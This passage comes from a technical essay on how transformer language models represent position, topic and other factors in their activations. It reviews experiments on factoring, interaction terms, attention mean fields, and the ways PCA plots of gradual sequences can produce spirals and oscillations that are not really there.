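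To find out what the dimensions represented, Shai and colleagues varied the symbols of one process at a time and held the other four fixed. The dimensions in which the activations varied added up to 14 when counted separately for each process, but the combined activations occupied only 12, so the processes shared few directions. During training, the two main directions of each process also moved closer to right angles with those of every other process. The token vectors at the input already showed this separation. They varied in about 12 dimensions, the number needed to represent each process's symbols separately, with two for each three-symbol alphabet and three for each four-symbol one.

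In another experiment, the processes formed a chain in which the symbol from one process changed the transition probabilities of the next. The factors were dependent but still conditionally independent, and the activations again settled at about 10 dimensions. Other architectures showed a weaker tendency. Simple recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time, used about 10 dimensions when their activations had 32 entries but about 16 when they had 64.

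### Factoring at the cost of accuracy

Shai and colleagues also broke the condition on purpose, by giving each token a probability ε of being replaced with a random one. This links the factors because an observer cannot tell which tokens are random, and a genuine token is informative about all five processes while a random one is informative about none.

Tracking factors separately can lose information even when there are only two. Suppose the four combinations of topic and tone are equally likely, and each token indicates both. Half of the tokens indicate the true combination, and the other half are drawn at random from the four. After the token "football, formal", that combination has a probability of 0.625 and each of the others 0.125. Football and formal each have a probability of 0.75, so their product is 0.5625, which is less than 0.625. If a later word confirms that the topic is football,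 the probability of a formal tone should rise to 0.625/0.75 ≈ 0.83. A network that tracked tone separately would leave it at 0.75.

At every noise level, from ε = 0.001 to ε = 0.5, the networks dropped to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. They stayed there when there was little noise, but with more noise they slowly expanded into further dimensions and their predictions improved. Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers have an inductive bias towards factoring, meaning that training tends to reach factored solutions first even when better ones exist.

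The experiment shows more clearly that networks learn separate factors first than that they have a lasting preference for them, since the factors did not stay separate when this greatly reduced accuracy. Gradient descent might learn the few most useful directions first, whatever they represent. Even without noise, the activations went through a phase with fewer than 10 dimensions before they settled. Training networks on a process whose most compact description is not a set of separate factors would help distinguish this explanation from a preference for separate factors.

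### How attention reads position and content

The number of dimensions explains why factors might have separate directions, but not why those directions should be perpendicular, since five planes fit into ten dimensions at many different angles. One reason for right angles is that they let the layers that read the activation pick out one factor with less noise. In the first example, "football" had the direction (3, 1) and "noun" had (1, 1), and a dot product with (0.5, −0.5) gave the strength of "football" alone. If "noun" were never present, (0.3, 0.1) would also work. This vector is less than half as long, so random noise in the activation would disturb the reading less than half as much. If the directions were perpendicular, ignoring "noun" would not add any noise to the reading.

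Attention heads offer a way to check how a real model reads the parts. The weight that a head gives to an earlier token is proportional to exp(s). The score s = hᵀWh′ compares the current token's activation h with the earlier token's activation h′, and W is a matrix the model has learned. Song and Zhong wrote each activation as pos + c, where c = ctx + resid is everything except position, and left out the overall mean for simplicity. Multiplying out gives four terms:

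s = posᵀW pos′ + posᵀW c′ + cᵀW pos′ + cᵀW c′.

In the heads Song and Zhong examined, the position–position term produced attention to neighbouring tokens. The content–content term produced attention to earlier copies of the current token, and also induction, in which a head attends to the token that followed an earlier copy. After "Ada Lovelace … Ada", for example, an induction head attends to "Lovelace", which helps the model continue the repetition. They infer that induction heads match tokens rather than memorise distances.

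These heads are selected examples, but a count across all of GPT-2's heads also suggests that position has a role of its own. In more than 43 per cent of them, the position–position term (here including the overall mean) was largest at the current token for over 80 per cent of positions. Nearby tokens have similar position components, so they tend to receive high scores too.

The content vector c includes the topic and the word's identity, and a head that attends to copies of a word presumably relies on the word's identity. The result therefore separates position from all content rather than from topic specifically. It applies most directly to GPT-2, where position affects the score only through the activations. BLOOM adds a distance penalty outside the four terms. In Llama 2, the rotation makes W itself depend on distance, so even the content–content term can vary with position.

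### What Theorem 2 proves

The four terms add up to the score in any network, but the parts interfere unless the two mixed terms are small. Perpendicular position and content vectors do not guarantee this. For example, the position vector (2, 0) is perpendicular to the content vector (0, 1). The mixed term posᵀW c′ is zero if W is the identity matrix, but 2 if W has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). Song and Zhong report that many heads in GPT-2 and BERT come close to keeping position and content separate: apart from noise, W consists of a part that acts on about 20 positional directions and a part that rescales individual coordinates. If the second part rescales all coordinates equally, the mixed terms are zero.

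Their Theorem 2 describes what a network could gain from near-orthogonality. If W is the sum of four matrices, one for each pairing of position and content, then exp(s) is approximately a product of four factors, each of which depends on one pairing and its matrix. Sums turn into products because exp(a + b) = exp(a) exp(b). The relative error is proportional to the largest dot product between a position vector and a content vector. A network could then change how a head responds to position while leaving its response to content almost unchanged.

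The theorem assumes that every activation is exactly one position vector plus one content vector, that none of these vectors is longer than 1, and that each of the four matrices is a combination of only a few pairs of these vectors. Random noise in the matrices does little harm as long as the sets of vectors are not too large. The length limit matters because making the vectors ten times as long can make the error in the score a hundred times as large. The theorem also concerns all non-positional content, whereas the cosines in Song and Zhong's table compare position only with the context component. Even those cosines are not small for Llama 2. Most importantly, the theorem shows that near-orthogonality would be useful, but it does not show that training produces it.

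### A direct test of additivity

A model's output probabilities are also exponentials. Apart from a final rescaling, the probability of a next token is proportional to exp(u·h), where h is the last layer's activation and u is that token's vector. If h = a + b, where a depends only on the topic and b only on the tone, this equals exp(u·a) exp(u·b). So if the topic doubles the odds of "goal" against some other word and the tone triples them, together they multiply the odds by six. An additive activation at the last layer can't represent any further effect that comes from combining the two.

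The experiments by Yan and colleagues, whose factors are the hidden task and the current token, fit this reasoning. They averaged the activations at one position for each combination of task k and token a, then compared two models of the averages. The additive model is the sum from the previous section, μ_t + θ_k + ν_a, which has 8 free vectors for three tasks and six tokens. The full model gives each of the 18 combinations its own vector. The interaction share is the part of the squared deviation among the averages that the additive model does not explain.

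The experiments included a regression task as well as the dice and the Markov chains (sequences whose next token depends on the current one). Each regression sequence alternates between an input x of six numbers and an output w·x plus noise, and the hidden weights w define the task. Because the inputs are continuous, the additive model, θ_k + Bx, uses one matrix B for all tasks, while the full model uses a different matrix for each task.

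| Sequences | What the best prediction depends on | Interaction share by depth |
|---|---|---|
| Dice | The task only | At most 1.3% at any layer |
| Regression | The product of the task's weights and the current input | Under 0.1% at layer 4, 4.0% at layer 10, 11.7% at layer 14 |
| Markov chains | The combination of task and current token | Under 0.1% at layer 0, 12.5% at layer 3, 42% at layer 4, 51% at layer 5 |

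In all three cases, task and token were almost perfectly additive in the early layers. The interaction between them grew only where the prediction depended on their combination, and mostly in the later layers. The networks apparently stored the two factors separately and combined them when the prediction required it.

Yan and colleagues interpret the late layers of the Markov model differently. When they added the model's own output scores to the regression as a third factor, the scores accounted for essentially all of the interaction. They conclude that the activation contains a signal for the next token rather than a genuine interaction between task and token. But the correct scores depend on the combination of task and token, so the two descriptions seem compatible.

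The networks also represented uncertainty about the task additively. Early in a sequence, when several tasks were still possible, the middle-layer activations were close to a weighted average of the three task vectors, with weights close to the correct probabilities. Weighted averages of three vectors lie in a triangle, which has two dimensions, the number predicted for separate storage.

### Factors in natural text

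The researchers chose the factors in all of these experiments, but factors in ordinary text are rarely independent. Legal texts are formal, football reports have their own vocabulary, and the first sentence of a news story differs from the tenth. Words can also make independent factors dependent, as in the example of the matching coins. "Great" may be sincere praise or a sarcastic complaint, so once it has been read, the writer's opinion and the presence of irony depend on each other, even if they were unrelated before. This problem did not arise in the noise-free experiments by Shai and colleagues, because every token revealed the symbol of every factor.

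Text also has long-range structure that may not reduce to a few factors. Yan and colleagues trained a transformer on random tokens with a hidden string of balanced brackets scattered among them. The number of unclosed brackets explained only 16 to 42 per cent of the variance in the activations, while the full history of brackets explained about 97 per cent. They did not determine which kinds of natural data have a compact summary.

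Correlation between factors does not by itself rule out storing them separately. Separate storage is exact as long as the factors are independent given the text so far. After a few paragraphs the topic is usually clear, and once one factor is certain, the joint probabilities are again a product of the separate ones. Even when weak links remained, the networks in the noise experiment kept the factors separate. Shai and colleagues add that large models are under extreme pressure to store factors separately because they have so much to represent. Twenty factors with four values each would take 60 dimensions if stored separately and over a trillion if stored jointly.

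This rules out storing every combination, but a network could still store some of them. The interaction between two four-valued factors takes 3 × 3 = 9 further dimensions. Twenty factors form 190 pairs, so all the pairwise interactions take 1,710 dimensions, which would fit into the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 2. Limited dimensions are therefore a good reason to expect pretrained models to lack most high-order interactions, but a weak reason to expect them to lack pairwise ones.

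## What the residual term contains: interactions between factors

Whether pretrained models store pairwise interactions is an empirical question. In a decomposition into position, context and residual, any interaction between position and context ends up in the residual term. Song and Zhong say that their residual vectors "capture higher-order effects", meaning interactions. But they also say, in their list of limitations, that the residual is not negligible, that it contains information about individual tokens, and that they did not study it thoroughly.

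### Why one observation is not enough

A residual term can contain interactions between the factors, effects of omitted factors, and noise. Suppose the main effects predict that one coordinate of the activation will be 3 at the tenth token of a football report, but in one report it is 5. We can't tell from this report alone why the two differ. If the values in four more football reports are 5, 6, 4 and 5, topic and position interact. If they are 1, 4, 2 and 3, the average over all five reports is 3, and the first report was unusual. If the value is 5 whenever the tenth token is "goal" and 1 whenever it is "the", the analysis has left out the word as a factor.

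A network normally produces the same activation each time it reads the same text, so "noise" here means all the differences between texts that the researcher has not turned into factors. In Song and Zhong's version, the sequence and position together determine the activation, so repeating a measurement would only produce the same vector. To get repeated observations, the researcher has to replace individual sequences with broader categories, such as topics, and collect several texts for each.

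With one observation per combination, statisticians can still test for interactions of a restricted form. Tukey's test, for example, tests for an interaction proportional to the product of the two main effects, but it can miss other forms.

Repetition separates interactions from noise, but not always from omitted factors. If the tenth word of every football report were "goal", the average would be 5 no matter how many reports one collected. The analysis would then attribute the word's effect to topic and position.

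### When everything is in the interaction

In the most extreme case, the main effects are zero and the interaction contains everything. Let a = 1 if the wording of a review is positive and a = −1 if it is negative. Let b = 1 if the writer is sincere and b = −1 if the writer is sarcastic. The network stores

h = a·b·v,

where v is a fixed vector.

| | Sincere (b = 1) | Sarcastic (b = −1) | Average |
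|---|---|---|---|
| Positive wording (a = 1) | v | −v | 0 |
| Negative wording (a = −1) | −v | v | 0 |
| Average | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every average is zero, so the residual term equals the activation and accounts for 100 per cent of the variance. The parallelogram rule predicts −v − v − v = −3v for the bottom right cell, but that cell contains v. Tukey's test would not detect the interaction, because the product of two zero main effects is zero.

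Yet this activation has a simple structure. It has only one direction, which represents the writer's opinion, and a linear probe can read that opinion perfectly. A researcher who had labelled the reviews by opinion would have found one large main effect and no interaction. Similarly, in the Othello network, multiplying the colour of a piece by the colour of the player about to move shows whether the piece belongs to that player, and probes read this product much better than they read the colour of the piece. An interaction can therefore mean that the researcher chose different factors from the ones the network represents.

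The zeros also depend on giving all four cells equal weight. If nine out of ten writers are sincere, the average over all positively worded reviews is 0.9v − 0.1v = 0.8v. The wording now appears to have a strong main effect, although the network has not changed.

### Interactions depend on the scale

Whether two factors interact also depends on the scale used to measure the outcome. Suppose the four combinations of two factors give the values 1, 2, 2 and 4. The interaction is 4 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 1. If we take logarithms to base 2, the values become 0, 1, 1 and 2, and the interaction is 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. The interaction disappears because the factors' effects multiply, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition.

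Psychologists have known about this problem for decades. *Discourse on measurement*, a paper on measurement in the social sciences, gives an example in which two experimental conditions have additive effects on the strength of a memory. If the probability of recall is a nonlinear function of that strength, the conditions interact in their effect on recall. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, trace the argument to a 1978 article by Geoff Loftus and warn against drawing conclusions about hidden psychological processes from such interactions.

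Some interactions remain under every order-preserving change of scale. *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times* states that such a change can remove an interaction if the lines in its plot do not cross, but not if they do. In the table above, positive wording raises the activation along v when the writer is sincere and lowers it when the writer is sarcastic. No order-preserving change of scale can remove this reversal. *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests* gives an example of the same pattern in genetics, a variant that increases a trait in one environment and decreases it in another.

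The direction of the interactions can also help identify their source. *The geometry of G × E* considers increasing transformations that stretch high values more than low ones, as 2ˣ does when it turns 0, 1, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 2, 4. Applied to additive data, such a transformation can only create interactions that all go the same way relative to the main effects. If an environment strengthens the effects of some genes and weakens those of others, a stretched scale of this kind cannot fully explain the interactions.

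These rules apply only to a single number, such as one coordinate or the dot product with one direction, because vectors have no order from low to high. A language model's output can be measured on several scales, and the same behaviour can show a positive interaction, none or a negative one depending on the scale. In the earlier example, the topic doubled the odds of "goal" and the tone tripled them. If the odds start at 1, the four combinations have odds of 1, 2, 3 and 6, and the interaction is 6 − 3 − 2 + 1 = 2. The interaction is zero for the logarithms of the odds and about −0.06 for the probabilities, which are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and 6/7.

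### Layer normalisation

Inside the network, layer normalisation subtracts the mean of each activation's entries, divides by their standard deviation and applies learned constants. In Song and Zhong's transformer equations, attention and the MLP take a normalised copy of the activation as input, while the residual stream keeps the original. Because the divisor differs from one activation to the next, the two copies can have different interactions between factors.

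The following example keeps only the division and uses the vector's length as the divisor.

| | Early, before | Late, before | Early, after | Late, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other topics | (0, 9) | (0, 16) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Football | (12, 9) | (12, 16) | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.6, 0.8) |

Before normalisation, football adds (12, 0) at both positions and the late position adds (0, 7) for both topics, so topic and position do not interact. Normalisation creates an interaction, because afterwards the late position shifts the football activation by (−0.2, 0.2) but does not change the activation for the other topic.

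Dividing each activation by its length can also remove an interaction. Suppose position determines the direction of an activation and topic determines its length. At two positions, the activations are (3, 4) and (4, 3) for one topic and (6, 8) and (8, 6) for the other. Their interaction is (8, 6) − (6, 8) − (4, 3) + (3, 4) = (1, −1). After division by length, the two topics have identical activations at each position, so the interaction and the main effect of topic are both zero.

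If the activations in a sample have similar lengths, normalisation acts almost like division by a constant, so it has little effect on interactions between factors. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* provides some evidence for this in GPT-2, Gemma-2 and Qwen-3. Before attention copies information from a token, it normalises the token's activation and multiplies it by a matrix. Applying these steps once to a word's average activation, instead of to each occurrence separately, reduced cosine similarity by at most about 0.005 per layer. This suggests that the nonlinearity has little effect on averages for a single word, but it could still produce larger interactions between factors that change the activation's length.

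### Words and word classes

Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, measured interactions directly. Their factors were the word, which they call the item, and its grammatical class, such as noun or verb. "Walk" can be either, so they could average many occurrences for each combination. They wrote the average activation of word i in class c as

M[i, c] = μ + α(i) + β(c) + γ(i, c).

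Here α is the main effect of the word, β is the main effect of the class, and γ is their interaction, which distinguishes "walk" as a verb from the sum of "walk" and "verb". Linguists have long disagreed about whether people store regular combinations of this kind as wholes or assemble them from parts.

Suppose the averages are (4, 3) for "walk" as a noun, (2, 2) for "walk" as a verb, (4, −3) for "run" as a noun and (2, −2) for "run" as a verb. The overall mean is (3, 0). The word effects are (0, 2.5) for "walk" and (0, −2.5) for "run", and the class effects are (1, 0) for nouns and (−1, 0) for verbs. Subtracting the mean and both effects from each average leaves an interaction of (0, 0.5) for "walk" as a noun and (0, −0.5) for "walk" as a verb, with the signs reversed for "run".

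Real averages contain errors because the contexts differ from one occurrence to the next, and these errors would inflate the size of γ. Houghton and colleagues therefore split the occurrences of each combination into two halves and ran the decomposition on each half. If the estimates are g₁ = γ + e₁ and g₂ = γ + e₂, where e₁ and e₂ are independent errors that average to zero, then

- the expected value of g₁·g₁ is |γ|² plus the expected squared length of the error,
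- the expected value of g₁·g₂ is |γ|² alone.

Houghton and colleagues estimated the interaction separately from two random halves of the data and used the dot product of the two estimates, g₁·g₂, as its squared size. Suppose there is no interaction, and the halves give (0.3, −0.4) and (0.4, 0.3). Each estimate has a squared length of 0.25, which could be mistaken for a small interaction, but their dot product is 0.12 − 0.12 = 0. A single dot product will rarely be exactly zero, so they repeated the random split 200 times and counted a component as present if the resulting 95 per cent interval excluded zero.

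The method was tested on artificial vectors with known components. With 24 observations per combination, an interaction that made up 10 per cent of the structure was estimated at 10.07 per cent. In about 5 per cent of cases with no interaction, the method wrongly detected one, which matches the intended false-positive rate. Raising the variation between contexts to 50 times the variation between words and classes hardly changed the estimates.

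Their second measure is the overlap between components, the fraction of one component's squared length that lies in the directions of another. In the example, the interaction lies entirely along the direction of the word effects, so its overlap with them is 100 per cent. Like the cosines between position and context, overlaps have to be compared with chance. Houghton and colleagues computed the chance level by projecting each component onto 200 random subspaces of the appropriate dimension.

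### An interaction that nobody planted

Houghton and colleagues first applied these measures to small networks trained on an artificial language with 60 words, 4 classes and 400 contexts. Each word occurred 24 times in each class, always in a different context. They computed the next-token probabilities by exponentiating and rescaling a weighted sum of the effects of the word, the class, their interaction and the context. By setting the weight of the interaction to zero, they could create a language in which the effects of word and class only add.

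Each network had a single hidden layer. Some networks were linear and others used ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. When the language had no interaction, the method still found an interaction in 45 per cent of the ReLU networks, compared with the 5 per cent expected from false positives. This could not happen in the linear networks, because a linear map of a sum is the sum of the mapped parts.

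A single hidden unit illustrates why ReLU differs. Suppose the unit starts at −1, and the word "walk" and the class "verb" each add 1. Before ReLU, the four combinations give −1, 0, 0 and 1, with no interaction. After ReLU, they give 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the unit responds only to "walk" as a verb and the interaction is 1.

These unplanned interactions were small, with a median share of 0.56 per cent of the word-and-class structure in the widest hidden layers. The 45 per cent is how often they were detected, not how large they were. Still, an interaction in a network's activations does not prove that the language has one. Activations are also an unreliable guide to the interactions a language does have, because narrow networks represented planted interactions only partly. In languages with large planted interactions, the share in the hidden layer could be far from the share in the data.

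### Six pretrained models

Houghton and colleagues then studied three OPT models trained on the BabyLM corpus, a small collection of child-friendly text, and three Pythia models trained on the Pile, which is thousands of times larger. The test sentences came from six grammatically annotated collections of English text. They used 78 word forms that each occurred at least ten times as a noun and ten times as a verb, and 49 nouns that each occurred at least ten times as a subject and ten times as an object. The table gives the results at the last layer. The first three columns of numbers leave out variation between contexts and add up to 100 per cent, while the last two use all the variation between tokens.

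| Model | Word (noun/verb) | Class (noun/verb) | Interaction (noun/verb) | Interaction, share of all variation (noun/verb) | Interaction, share of all variation (subject/object) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabyLM 125M | 83.2% | 6.9% | 9.9% | 4.2% | 1.9% |
| BabyLM 350M | 81.0% | 6.4% | 12.6% | 4.7% | 2.2% |
| BabyLM 1.3B | 84.3% | 4.9% | 10.8% | 3.2% | 1.9% |
| Pythia 160M | 68.8% | 7.7% | 23.5% | 7.5% | 3.1% |
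| Pythia 410M | 65.6% | 9.5% | 24.8% | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 67.0% | 8.4% | 24.6% | 6.8% | 2.8% |

For nouns and verbs, the interaction was larger than the main effect of class in every model. For subjects and objects, the two were similar in size. The interaction made up less than 1 per cent of the word-and-class structure at layer 0 and grew in later layers. One would expect this, since the model starts with the same vector for "walk" whether it is a noun or a verb.

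The last two columns show how little of a residual term may be interaction. Word and class together explained between 21 and 41 per cent of the variation between tokens. With only one observation per combination, all the remaining variation would go into the residual. Interaction made up only about 3 to 10 per cent of this remainder, and the rest was variation between contexts within the same combination.

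The main effects of word and class were close to perpendicular. Less than 0.7 per cent of the word effect lay along the class direction, although this was 4 to 13 times the chance level. The interaction overlapped far more with the main effects. The share of the interaction that lay in the directions spanned by word and class was 11 to 24 per cent for nouns and verbs, and 7 to 18 per cent for subjects and objects. Chance levels were between 1 and 6 per cent. Removing the main-effect directions from an activation would therefore also remove part of the interaction.

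One possible reason is that class changes the strength of the word effect. In the example with "walk" and "run", the word effect and the interaction add up to (0, 3) for "walk" as a noun and (0, 2) for "walk" as a verb, so the vectors differ only in length. Normalisation could change such an interaction, so it matters where one measures it. Houghton and colleagues repeated the measurement after the linear map that turns the last activation into output scores. The interaction's share changed by at most 4.5 percentage points, but the share of the noun–verb main effect more than doubled in all three BabyLM models.

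They also trained probes to distinguish the two classes separately for each word, after removing the class direction that all words share. In the largest models, the probes distinguished nouns from verbs with 90 per cent accuracy for BabyLM and 94 per cent for Pythia, and subjects from objects with 80 and 84 per cent. With shuffled labels, accuracy stayed near 50 per cent. Houghton and colleagues conclude that the interaction contains information about class. However, with two classes, a word's two interaction vectors are always equal and opposite, so a large interaction separates the classes by definition. The probe results also show that the difference is reliable enough to recognise in single occurrences, although these still contained variation from their contexts, which the probes could use.

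Context is the most obvious alternative explanation, because "the" tends to precede nouns and "to" often precedes verbs. To test this, Houghton and colleagues trained a linear map on other words to predict a token's activation from the previous token's. At the last layer, the map explained only 8 to 21 per cent of the interaction, and a nonlinear version did hardly any better. So most of the interaction is not information carried over from the previous token in the same way for every word.

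This leaves open whether the interaction is grammatical. "Park" usually means a green space as a noun and leaving a car somewhere as a verb. Meaning is an omitted factor that changes with the combination of word and class, so repeated observations cannot separate its effect from a grammatical interaction. Separating them would require comparing words that keep nearly the same meaning in both classes with words that do not.

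### Attention mean fields

Another way to divide activations is to ask what a word's average activation would be if attention always behaved as it does on average. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* does this for the 1,000 most frequent tokens of each model. For a given head, let P_st be the average total attention that word s pays to word t over a large collection of texts. The predicted average output of the head for word s is

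ẑ_s = Σ_t P_st v(c_t),

where c_t is the average activation of word t and v is the function that determines what the head copies from it. The prediction starts from the input vectors, adds these outputs at each layer, applies the MLP to the result and passes it on to the next layer. Once P is known, it needs no further text.

This procedure predicts each word's average activation at every layer, which is the overall mean plus the word's main effect. Averaged over layers, the cosine between predicted and measured deviations from the mean was 0.91 for GPT-2, 0.83 for Gemma-2 and 0.82 for Qwen-3-14B. Running each word through the network without context gave 0.80, 0.69 and 0.52 for the same models. The predicted directions were thus fairly accurate, but the predictions were still off by 43 to 64 per cent of a word's typical distance from the mean. Most of the error at each step came from applying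 the MLP to an average instead of to individual activations, since a nonlinear function of an average generally differs from the average of the function. For two Llama models, this error was large enough to need a separate correction.

A second version of the prediction is specific to one text. It takes the words that actually occur before a token and divides attention among them according to their usual shares. This prediction ignores word order. The difference between a head's actual output z and the predicted output ẑ splits into two sums,

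z − ẑ = Σ_t (A_t − Â_t) v_t + Σ_t Â_t (v_t − v̄_t).

A_t is the head's actual attention to word t, and Â_t is its predicted attention. v_t is the vector the head copies from word t in this text, and v̄_t is the average of that vector over all texts. The first sum is large when attention differs from the prediction, and the second is large when the context has changed the copied vectors.

Early in training, these deviations contributed almost nothing to the model's performance. In Pythia models with 160 million, 1.4 billion and 12 billion parameters, replacing attention with the prediction left the loss (the error in predicting the next token) practically unchanged up to about step 100, even though the loss was falling steeply as the models trained. From about step 128, the replacement began to raise the loss. This effect grew rapidly as induction heads formed and continued to grow afterwards.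 The replacement covered about 65 per cent of the tokens, since the statistics existed only for frequent ones.

The paper compares four kinds of prompt in fully trained models. The deviation is 1 minus the cosine between z and ẑ, averaged over heads. The figures below are for GPT-2.

| Prompt | Deviation | From unusual attention | From changed vectors | Increase in loss after replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
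| Random tokens with a repeated passage | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.09 | 9.19 |
| Five examples of a task, then a question | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 9.90 |
| Ordinary web text | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 2.36 |
| Random tokens without repetition | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.07 | −0.82 |

An increase of 9.19 means the typical probability of the correct token falls by a factor of about 10,000. Deviations were largest for the two kinds of prompt where the answer depends on earlier text. But they were the same for ordinary text and random tokens, even though replacing attention harmed predictions only on ordinary text. Random sequences are unlike the text used to compute the averages, so heads deviate from the prediction even when the context contains nothing useful. We therefore can't infer how much the model relies on a deviation from its size alone.

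Inspecting individual heads gives a better idea of what the residual term contains. The 20 heads in GPT-2 with the largest systematic deviations included three induction heads, five heads that earlier research had found to copy names, and five that moved information about absolute position. In those last five, 90 to 99 per cent of the variation in a head's output for a given word lay in GPT-2's positional directions. The researchers also translated the eight largest deviations of one other head into words, and all eight corresponded to the topic of the document.

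Position and topic are in the remainder here, whereas in Song and Zhong's decomposition they are the main effects and word identity goes into the residual. The remainders differ, even though the network is the same, because this analysis averages by word and Song and Zhong's averages over texts and positions.

Deviations can also encode the task a prompt demonstrates. After prompts such as "hot: cold, fast: slow", the researchers averaged the output of selected heads in Gemma-2-2B at the final colon and subtracted the mean-field prediction. They then added the resulting vector to a prompt without examples, such as "good:". With ten heads chosen by an established causal method, the model gave the correct opposite in 82 per cent of cases, compared with 57 per cent when they added the average output without subtracting anything. For past tenses, the subtraction raised accuracy from 47 to 87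 per cent. Choosing heads by the size of their deviation was less reliable, with an accuracy of 76 per cent for opposites but 1 per cent for capital cities. In GPT-2, the vector for capitals made the model answer all 120 test questions with a capital city, but almost always the wrong one.

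## Smooth curves and low dimension: what the spiral of positions shows

Song and Zhong plotted the position components with PCA, one point per position, and found smooth curves, often spirals. BERT's curve was more complicated than the others. PCA produces arcs and loops for almost any sequence of vectors that changes gradually, even if nothing in the sequence rotates or repeats, so a spiral alone doesn't show that the network stores position as an angle.

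### A path that never turns back

Suppose a text has four positions, and each step to the next position raises a new coordinate from 0 to 1. No coordinate goes back down, so every step leads further from the start. The mean vector is (0.75, 0.5, 0.25), the first principal direction is (1, √2, 1)/2 and the second is (1, 0, −1)/√2. The scores in the table are the dot products of the centred vectors with these directions.

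| Position | Vector | Score on first component | Score on second component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0, 0) | −0.85 | −0.35 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | −0.35 | 0.35 |
| 3 | (1, 1, 0) | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 4 | (1, 1, 1) | 0.85 | −0.35 |

In a plot of the second score against the first, the four points form an arch. The first scores follow half a period of a cosine wave, and the second scores follow a full period. For a path of this kind with T positions, the score of component k at position t is proportional to cos(πk(t − ½)/T), so each further component adds half a period.

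The shapes in the plots are Lissajous curves, and they follow from trigonometry. If the first component is cos θ, the second is cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, apart from scale, so plotting the second against the first gives a parabola. The third, cos 3θ, gives an S-shaped curve when plotted against the first and a loop against the second.

### Why the components are waves

Other gradual sequences give similar results. PCA scores depend only on the dot products between the centred vectors, so two sequences with the same table of dot products have the same plot. If the vectors change at a similar rate throughout the text, the dot product of any two is roughly a function g(d) of the distance d between their positions.

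The components are the patterns over positions that this table merely rescales. Multiplying the table by a pattern replaces the value at position t with a weighted sum of all the values, in which the two values at distance d have weight g(d). A wave keeps its form under this operation because

cos(ω(t + d)) + cos(ω(t − d)) = 2 cos(ωd) cos(ωt).

The wave's values at distance d on either side of t add up to its value at t times 2 cos(ωd). The whole sum is therefore the same wave multiplied by g(0) + 2 Σ g(d) cos(ωd), where d runs from 1 upwards. This result is only approximate near the start and end of the text, where some neighbours are missing. *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems* (Park, 2024) derives a similar connection between principal components and waves for physical systems on a regular grid.

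The multiplier is also the variance the wave accounts for. If g falls off gradually, slow waves have the largest multipliers, because cos(ωd) stays positive over the distances at which g is large. For fast waves, positive and negative terms cancel. The first few components are therefore the slowest waves.

The first component usually follows the overall movement from the first position to the last. The second must be uncorrelated with the first, so it has to turn back somewhere. The third typically turns twice. These turns may reflect only this requirement that the components be uncorrelated. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* (2016), which presents a method for separating factors in brain recordings, notes that components at right angles to one another can be difficult to interpret for similar reasons.

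### The random walk as a null model

A null model shows what PCA produces when there is nothing to find. The usual null model for a sequence of vectors is a random walk, in which each vector equals the previous one plus a random step. In a high-dimensional space, these steps are nearly perpendicular to each other, so the walk behaves like the path in the table above, but with more steps.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, showed that in a long walk with many more dimensions than steps, component k has a variance share of

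6/(π²k²).

The first three components thus account for about 61, 15 and 7 per cent of the variance, and the first twelve together for about 95 per cent. The four-position example is consistent with this. With T positions, the variance of component k is proportional to 1/(2 − 2cos(πk/T)), which gives shares of 68, 20 and 12 per cent for T = 4. As T grows, the shares approach the percentages above.

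A random walk of 1,000 steps moves by about the same amount in 1,000 nearly perpendicular directions, yet three principal components account for 83 per cent of its variance. Finding that a few components account for most of the variance is therefore poor evidence that a network stores position in a few dimensions. When Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated such a walk in 10,000 dimensions, the component scores differed from the predicted cosines by less than the width of the plotted lines. In 1,000 dimensions, the curves were noisier but had the same shapes. The 1,000-dimensional simulation is closer to GPT-2, where Song and Zhong compared about 512 positions in 768 dimensions.

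Song and Zhong also report the stable rank of the position components, which is their total variance divided by the variance of the first principal component. For GPT-2 on OpenWebText it is about 1.9 at layers 1 to 8, so the first component has about 53 per cent of the variance. By this measure, GPT-2's position components are slightly less concentrated than the random walk, which has a stable rank of π²/6 ≈ 1.64. In Llama 2 the stable rank falls from 52 at layer 0, where the model has no positional signal, to 1.00 at layer 1. Almost all the variation then lies along one line, so the second dimension of a spiral plot for Llama 2 shows only a small part of it, magnified by the scale of the axis.

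Differences from the null model can be informative. Earlier researchers had plotted how a network's parameters move during training and found most of the variance in the first two components. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein developed their null model, a random walk, for such plots. They found that the path of ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, resembled a random walk except that its first component was larger than the model predicted. They took this as a sign that training moved the parameters in a consistent direction over long stretches.

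### Phantom oscillations in brain recordings

Neuroscientists have the same problem with recordings over time. Maxwell Shinn's *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023) showed that smooth signals, and copies of one brief signal shifted in time, have oscillating principal components even when nothing in the data oscillates. For example, if many neurons each become active once, briefly and at different times, PCA describes this wave of activity as a sum of oscillations, though no neuron oscillates. Activation coordinates that are each large in only one stretch of a text could have the same effect.

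*Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023), a commentary on Shinn's paper, compares PCA of smooth signals to a low-pass filter, which keeps slow changes and removes fast ones. Many different signals look alike after such a filter, just as many different datasets have similar principal components. The commentary illustrates this with three sets of points that have the same components: a single cloud, two overlapping clouds and a line drawing of a dinosaur. Dyer and Kording also mention that jPCA, a method for finding rotations in neural activity, can find rotations that do not exist.

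Repeating the analysis on new data would not reveal the problem. If Song and Zhong had computed the position components from a second sample of texts, the components would also have changed gradually with position, and PCA would have produced a similar curve. The split-half method that Houghton and colleagues used would not help either, because the smoothness is present in both halves.

### What Theorem 1 implies

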